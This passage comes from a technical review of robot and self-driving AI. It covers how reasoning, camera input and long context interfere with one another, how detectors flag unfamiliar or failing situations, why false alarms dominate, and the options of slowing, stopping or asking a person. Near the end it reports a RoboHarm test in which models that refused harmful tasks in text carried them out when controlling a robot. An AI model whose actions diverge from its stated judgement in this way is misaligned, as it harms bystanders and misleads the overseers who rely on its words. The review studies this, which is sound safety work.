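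*LMGenDrive* (2026) comes closer to combining reasoning, multimodal input and long context. Its driving model uses several cameras and a language model, generates future camera views, and trains on long sequences. In CARLA, its driving score dropped to 53.4 without the generated views and to 55.6 without the long-sequence training. Each test removed one part from the full system, so we can't tell from the results whether the parts reinforce each other.

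Giving a model more camera views doesn't guarantee that it will use them when it reasons. *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (2026) describes a test in which VLMs answered questions about a drive using either all the camera views or only the front one. Losing the side and rear views substantially reduced most models' overall scores. But scores on questions about driving decisions stayed fairly high, with several models above 95 on planning, apparently because the models gave answers that suit most roads. If a model reasons this way, extra cameras and reasoning can each raise its score on different questions without working together.

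None of these driving studies compared how its components combine on familiar roads with how they combine under a distribution shift. The premise that they work better together is therefore untested for cars in unfamiliar conditions, where it matters most.

### How the ingredients get in each other's way

Reasoning, multimodal input and long context all use the same limited computing time. π0.7 needs 38 milliseconds to plan in its simplest form, but up to 127 with history and subgoal images. Generating a new set of subgoal images takes another 1.25 seconds, even on four data-centre processors. The robot keeps moving during that time, using the older images. This is usually acceptable when it is folding a shirt, but a car at 65 mph would travel 36 metres before the new images arrived.

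Alpamayo-R1 uses 99 of the 100 milliseconds that NVIDIA allows, so it could process a longer history only by reasoning less, or reason more only by shortening the history. Tests that don't account for computing time can't reveal this conflict. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their study assumes delay isn't critical, and their scenes don't change while the planner runs.

Longer inputs can also dilute attention, the operation a network uses to combine information from its tokens. Attention gives every token a weight, and the weights add up to one. If a token showing a closure sign gets 50 times the weight of an ordinary token, it has 50/3,250, or 1.5%, of the total weight among 3,200 ordinary tokens, but less than 0.2% among 32,000. Training can increase the sign's weight, but only if the training data include examples where doing so improves the network's output, and rare signs provide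 few such examples.

To keep the history from crowding out the current image, Dong and colleagues gave their policy's action expert a direct connection to that image, in addition to the inferred subtask. Removing the connection lowered success from 52.3% to 47.7%, but with 260 trials of each version, the difference could be chance. Even with the connection, the policy scored only 42.6% on tasks that involve transferring objects, while a rival method scored 63.8%. The researchers attribute the low score to competition between the history and visual detail.

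Reasoning may also disturb fine control. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that turning on thinking in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 improved perception and planning, but significantly lowered success on tasks that need precise actions, such as alignment. *CoT4AD* (2025) reports that a driving model did best when it combined perception, question answering and predicted future scenes, but its success rate fell when it predicted too many scenes.

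Systems with several modules can also pass errors from one to the next. In Hu and colleagues' system, a detector decides when the VLA has finished a command. A 10% error rate did no harm, but at higher rates, false reports that a command was complete drastically reduced success because the planner moved on to the next step too soon. Written memory carries a similar risk. If a driving model wrongly records that its car reached a junction first, the mistake stays in its prompt for later decisions. Yan and colleagues therefore include a training stage in which the model has to rely on its own notes, which may contain mistakes, instead of perfect ones.

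Improving one module on its own can make the whole system worse. When Hu and colleagues gave a small VLA further training in the simulator they used for testing, its success rate on long tasks under the planner fell from 41.3% to 7.5%. They think the VLA had become worse at following differently worded commands. In a separate test, they trained π0.5 on a single instruction, and the whole system's success rate fell from 73.3% to 32.0%. A planner can only help with a new task if the controller can still follow instructions it was not trained on.

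## Recognising a new situation and falling back safely

When neither the planner nor the controller can handle a new situation, the system may still avoid harm. A robot that stops in front of an unfamiliar air fryer fails at its task but hurts nobody. A car that can't interpret a strange road layout is safe if it detects the problem in time and still has room to slow down or pull over.

Recognising a new situation and falling back safely depends on whether the input is unusual, whether the policy is likely to fail, and whether a safe action is left. These don't always go together. A deer is unusual input for a driving model that has trained only on pedestrians, but the model can usually brake for it. A closed ramp may look almost like an open one, and a policy that overlooks the sign will take it. If a car at 65 mph first detects a wall ten metres ahead, an alarm would be correct but too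 late for the car to stop.

### How detectors work

One way to detect unusual input is to measure its distance from the training data. Raw pixels are a poor basis for this, because a change of light alters nearly all of them. Developers therefore use the policy's internal features, the numbers that the network computes from the images and the instruction. They store these as vectors for many familiar situations, find the stored vector zᵢ that is most similar to the new input z, and calculate

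novelty = 1 − maxᵢ cos(z, zᵢ),

where cos is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the most similar stored vector has a cosine of 0.97, the novelty is 0.03. An alarm goes off when the novelty is well above its usual level. This method needs no examples of unfamiliar situations. But if the network has learned to ignore closure signs, an open ramp and a closed one may have nearly the same features, and the distance won't reveal the difference.

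Another way is to check whether the policy agrees with itself. Policies that turn random noise into motion, as π0.7 and Alpamayo do, can draft several plans for the same scene. Suppose a car drafts ten paths around an object, and a share p of them pass on the left. The entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

is 0 if all ten pass on the left, 0.47 if nine do, and 1 if they split evenly. Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VLA-Scope*, describe a detector called FIPER that combines the entropy of planned actions with the novelty of the observation. High entropy can be harmless, since there may be two good ways round the object. Low entropy can be misleading, because a policy can be consistently wrong. The robots that fetched the soup regardless of the instruction would probably have planned to do so in every draft.

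A third approach is to predict failure directly. Developers run the policy many times, record which runs fail, and train a small second model to give those runs higher scores. They can set the alarm threshold with a method called conformal prediction. For example, they could take 99 successful runs that they didn't use for training, sort the highest score from each, and use the 95th value as the threshold. If another successful run comes from the same population, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it will exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time. FAIL-Detect, another detector that Zhu and colleagues describe, uses conformal prediction to set a threshold that changes during the run.

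The 5% limit applies to false alarms, not to missed failures. Developers most want a detector under a distribution shift, but the limit no longer holds there because the new runs come from a different population.

### Unusual input and likely failure

VLA-Scope uses one model to detect unusual input and another to predict failure. Zhu and colleagues tested it on OpenVLA with 500 familiar starting scenes and 1,400 altered ones, 200 for each of the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus. OpenVLA succeeded in 751 (54%) of the altered runs, so stopping the robot in every altered scene would have prevented more successes than failures.

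The first model examines the opening image and the instruction before the robot moves. It flagged 84.6% of the altered scenes and 6.2% of the familiar ones. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that a random altered scene gets a higher score than a random familiar one, was 0.945, where guessing would give 0.5. The model detected every change of camera view but only 61% of changes in object layout. The policy failed in 45 of the 216 altered runs that the model missed (21%), compared with 46% of all altered runs.

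The model also identified the kind of change correctly 91% of the time, but the kind of change only weakly predicts whether a run will fail. OpenVLA failed in 77.5% of runs with a changed camera view and 27.5% of runs with a changed layout. A predictor that used only the kind of change had a ROC-AUC of 0.67 for failure.

The second model also uses evidence from the run itself, including how large and jerky the movements have been and a running average of the policy's internal features. Zhu and colleagues compared it with two other recent detectors, ActProbe and SAFE, which they retrained on the same runs. The table shows the ROC-AUC for predicting failure in runs of up to 220 actions.

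| Detector | Evidence used | After 30 actions | After 60 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Scope | Movements, internal features, kind of change | 0.768 | 0.850 |
| ActProbe | Movements, instruction | 0.760 | 0.813 |
| SAFE, simple network | Internal features | 0.729 | 0.806 |
| SAFE, recurrent network | Internal features | 0.687 | 0.741 |

The researchers held out one of the ten tasks at a time, so all of these scores come from tasks the detectors had not trained on. But the ten tasks are similar, differing mainly in where the objects are, and the detectors had trained on all seven kinds of change. The scores therefore don't show how well the detectors would handle a new kind of change. The distance method gives a better indication of that, since it wasn't trained on altered scenes. Its ROC-AUC for detecting them was 0.818, well below the trained model's 0.945.

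After 60 actions, VLA-Scope's failure score was above its threshold in 71% of the runs that would fail and 13% of those that would succeed. A robot that stopped at the first alarm would have done worse, because the score fluctuates. Within those 60 actions, the score crossed the threshold at least once in 84% of the failures and 51% of the successes.

### Why most alarms are false

Failures were common in that test, but dangerous situations are rare on ordinary roads, and this makes even a good detector's alarms unreliable. Suppose that 1 situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a detector catches 95% of the dangerous ones and raises a false alarm in 1% of the rest. In 100,000 situations, it catches 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900. The share of alarms that are right is

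95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%,

or about 9%. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

After 60 actions, about 83% of VLA-Scope's alarms were right, because 46% of the runs failed. If only one run in 1,000 failed and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% would be right.

A second check on every alarm could reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 90% of the alarms that passed both checks would be right, but the share of dangerous situations missed would rise from 5% to almost 10%. But two checks that use the same cameras or the same internal features will often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

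The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how the system responds to an alarm. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by saving the state of the simulator and the policy at points during a run, then resuming from there with different responses. The study ran 128,340 such branches with OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. An accurate alarm can still come too late for the robot to recover, and an unnecessary intervention can spoil a run that would have succeeded. If the robot responds by stopping and starting again, the harm from unnecessary restarts outweighs the benefit of early stops above a false-alarm rate of 2.0% to 3.3%, even with an idealised detector.

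An invented example shows why the limit is so low. Suppose that 4 runs in 100 fail, and that stopping a failing run early saves half a run's time. A perfect detector then saves two runs' worth of time. If each unnecessary restart wastes a whole run, two false alarms among the 96 successful runs, or about 2%, cancel that saving. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues count only the cost of completing the task, so the limit would be looser if a missed failure could injure someone.

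### Slowing down and stopping

Slowing down causes little disruption, so it is a suitable response when an alarm may be false. It also gives the robot or car more time to gather evidence before it does something it can't undo. But slowing down helps only if the system then makes the right decision. The Waymo car that came to the flooded road, for example, slowed down but kept going.

Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm at a table, though not if the arm is holding a pan over a flame. A walking robot may fall if its motors stop mid-step. On a freeway, a car that stops in its lane becomes an obstacle. If another car hits it at 65 mph, the crash has about ten times the energy it would have had if the first car had slowed to 45 mph instead of stopping, because crash energy grows with the square of the closing speed (65 mph versus 20 mph).

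The better fallback is to stop on the shoulder, but getting there may involve changing lanes, which requires the car to perceive and plan correctly just after an alarm has cast doubt on its ability to do either. Construction may also have closed the shoulder. A fallback should therefore depend as little as possible on the component that may be failing. A simple, separate rule to brake for any solid surface that the lidar detects might have kept TransFuser++ from hitting the printed wall. Such a rule would also cause false alarms, for example at steam or a drifting plastic bag.

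### Asking a person

A person can often handle a situation that the model can't. According to the survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), wherever commercial robotics companies disclose a fallback, it is a person. For example, Amazon's picking robot leaves difficult items to warehouse workers, and the maker of the NEO home robot offers remote supervision for chores the robot can't yet do alone.

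If a car at 65 mph asks a remote operator for help, and the operator needs ten seconds to understand the scene, the car travels 290 metres before it gets an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models software agents that send their questions to the same person, who is only sometimes available. While an agent waits, it can work on other parts of its task, or find the answer itself and withdraw the question. A car in a live lane has no other work to do, so before it asks, it needs a safe way to wait.

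Many cars can also request help at once. If 1,000 cars use the detector from the base-rate example and each meets 100 situations an hour, the fleet sends about 1,094 requests an hour, 999 of them unnecessary. At 30 seconds per request, answering them takes about nine operators working full time, so a team of ten can just keep up. If an event such as the San Francisco power cut then causes all 1,000 cars to request help at the same moment, the team needs 50 minutes to answer them, even if no other requests arrive.

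More operators would shorten the queue, but a company can't easily keep enough staff for a rare emergency. The cars need a default action that is safe even if no operator answers, and that remains safe when hundreds of cars take it together. Stopping at a dark traffic light fails the second condition, as the jams in San Francisco showed.

### What Google DeepMind measures

Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for decisions of this kind, along with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. The benchmark tests the VLM that plans a robot's task and gives commands to the VLA. Parada writes that it measures whether this planner refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human intervention when uncertain. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* adds that the benchmark covers limits on the robot's payload and reach, and decisions to stop or continue. For example, a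 planner should recognise that a box is too heavy before the robot tries to lift it.

*ARC* (2026) reports that no model tested on ASIMOV-2.0, an earlier version of the benchmark, reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot's body.

Neither launch announcement includes scores for ASIMOV-Agentic. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), refers readers to a separate safety report for evaluations of how the planner handles uncertainty. The card also forbids using the model for safety-critical work, including transportation.

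The announcements do include results for related abilities. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the planner halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, gives the company's score for detecting people within a metre as 93.0%, up from 51.1% for the previous model. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that a similar function of Gemini Robotics 1.5 is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

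A test of asking for help also has to penalise unnecessary requests, or a model could get a perfect score by always asking. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) gives planners a "help" action and divides the total penalty for their requests by the number of tasks they complete safely. Its results also show that a planner may fail to detect that it needs help. All five models tested watered a plant safely when the grasp was easy and no hazard was nearby. With a power strip close to the plant, they succeeded safely in 0% to 73% of trials. In one of the watering tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both watered the plant every time, but GPT-4o did so safely in 73% of trials and GPT-4o mini in none.

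### Whether reasoning models know their limits

A reasoning model can write that it doesn't understand a sign or can't reach a shelf, which is more informative than a distance score. But such a statement improves safety only if it is accurate and affects what the model does. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), a paper on software agents, measures an agent's stated belief about whether a task is feasible separately from whether the agent goes ahead or holds back, and compares the two.

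Robots can fail to fall back safely even when the model controlling them recognises a problem. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a test called RoboHarm, in which six leading models refused harmful tasks 72% of the time when they answered in text but only 18% of the time when they controlled a real robot. The tasks were harmful rather than unfamiliar, but the result suggests that a correct written judgement may not stop the robot from acting, much as a correct reasoning trace may not change a car's path.

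The judgements are also unreliable. *FailBench* (2026) tested whether 13 detectors could tell if a robot's attempt had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. The detectors did better when large movements showed whether the attempt had succeeded, and were close to guessing when success depended on fine physical contact, such as whether a part had clicked into place. Recognising that an attempt has failed should be easier than predicting that it will. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 correctly identifies which of five stages of a task a video frame shows 57.4% of the time, which was better than rival models. It is still often wrong, and a robot that wrongly judges a task to be nearly finished has no reason to ask for help.

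In FailBench, general-purpose models consistently detected failures better than purpose-built detectors, and further training on failures could make a model worse on data from other sources. So broad knowledge seems to help a model recognise failure in unfamiliar recordings. Gemma-4-12B's abstentions on driving questions with missing images are also encouraging, but a model can notice a missing image much more easily than it can notice that it has misunderstood a sign.

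Even a correct warning can come too late if the model is slow to generate it. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports a test of eight VLMs on difficult simulated routes. The models completed 19.8% of the routes safely when the simulator paused for them to respond. When it kept running, they completed 0.7% safely, and collisions were 12.3 times as frequent.

On this evidence, reasoning models can describe dangers and doubts more fully than other detectors, but there is no good evidence that writing out their reasoning makes them better at predicting their own failures. None of these studies compares the same model's requests for help with reasoning on and off. Researchers could make this comparison in a simulator by saving the state whenever the model asks for help, and at comparable moments when it doesn't, then letting the policy continue from each without help. If reasoning helps the model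 predict its own failures, then with reasoning on it should ask for help in more of the runs that go on to fail, without raising more false alarms.
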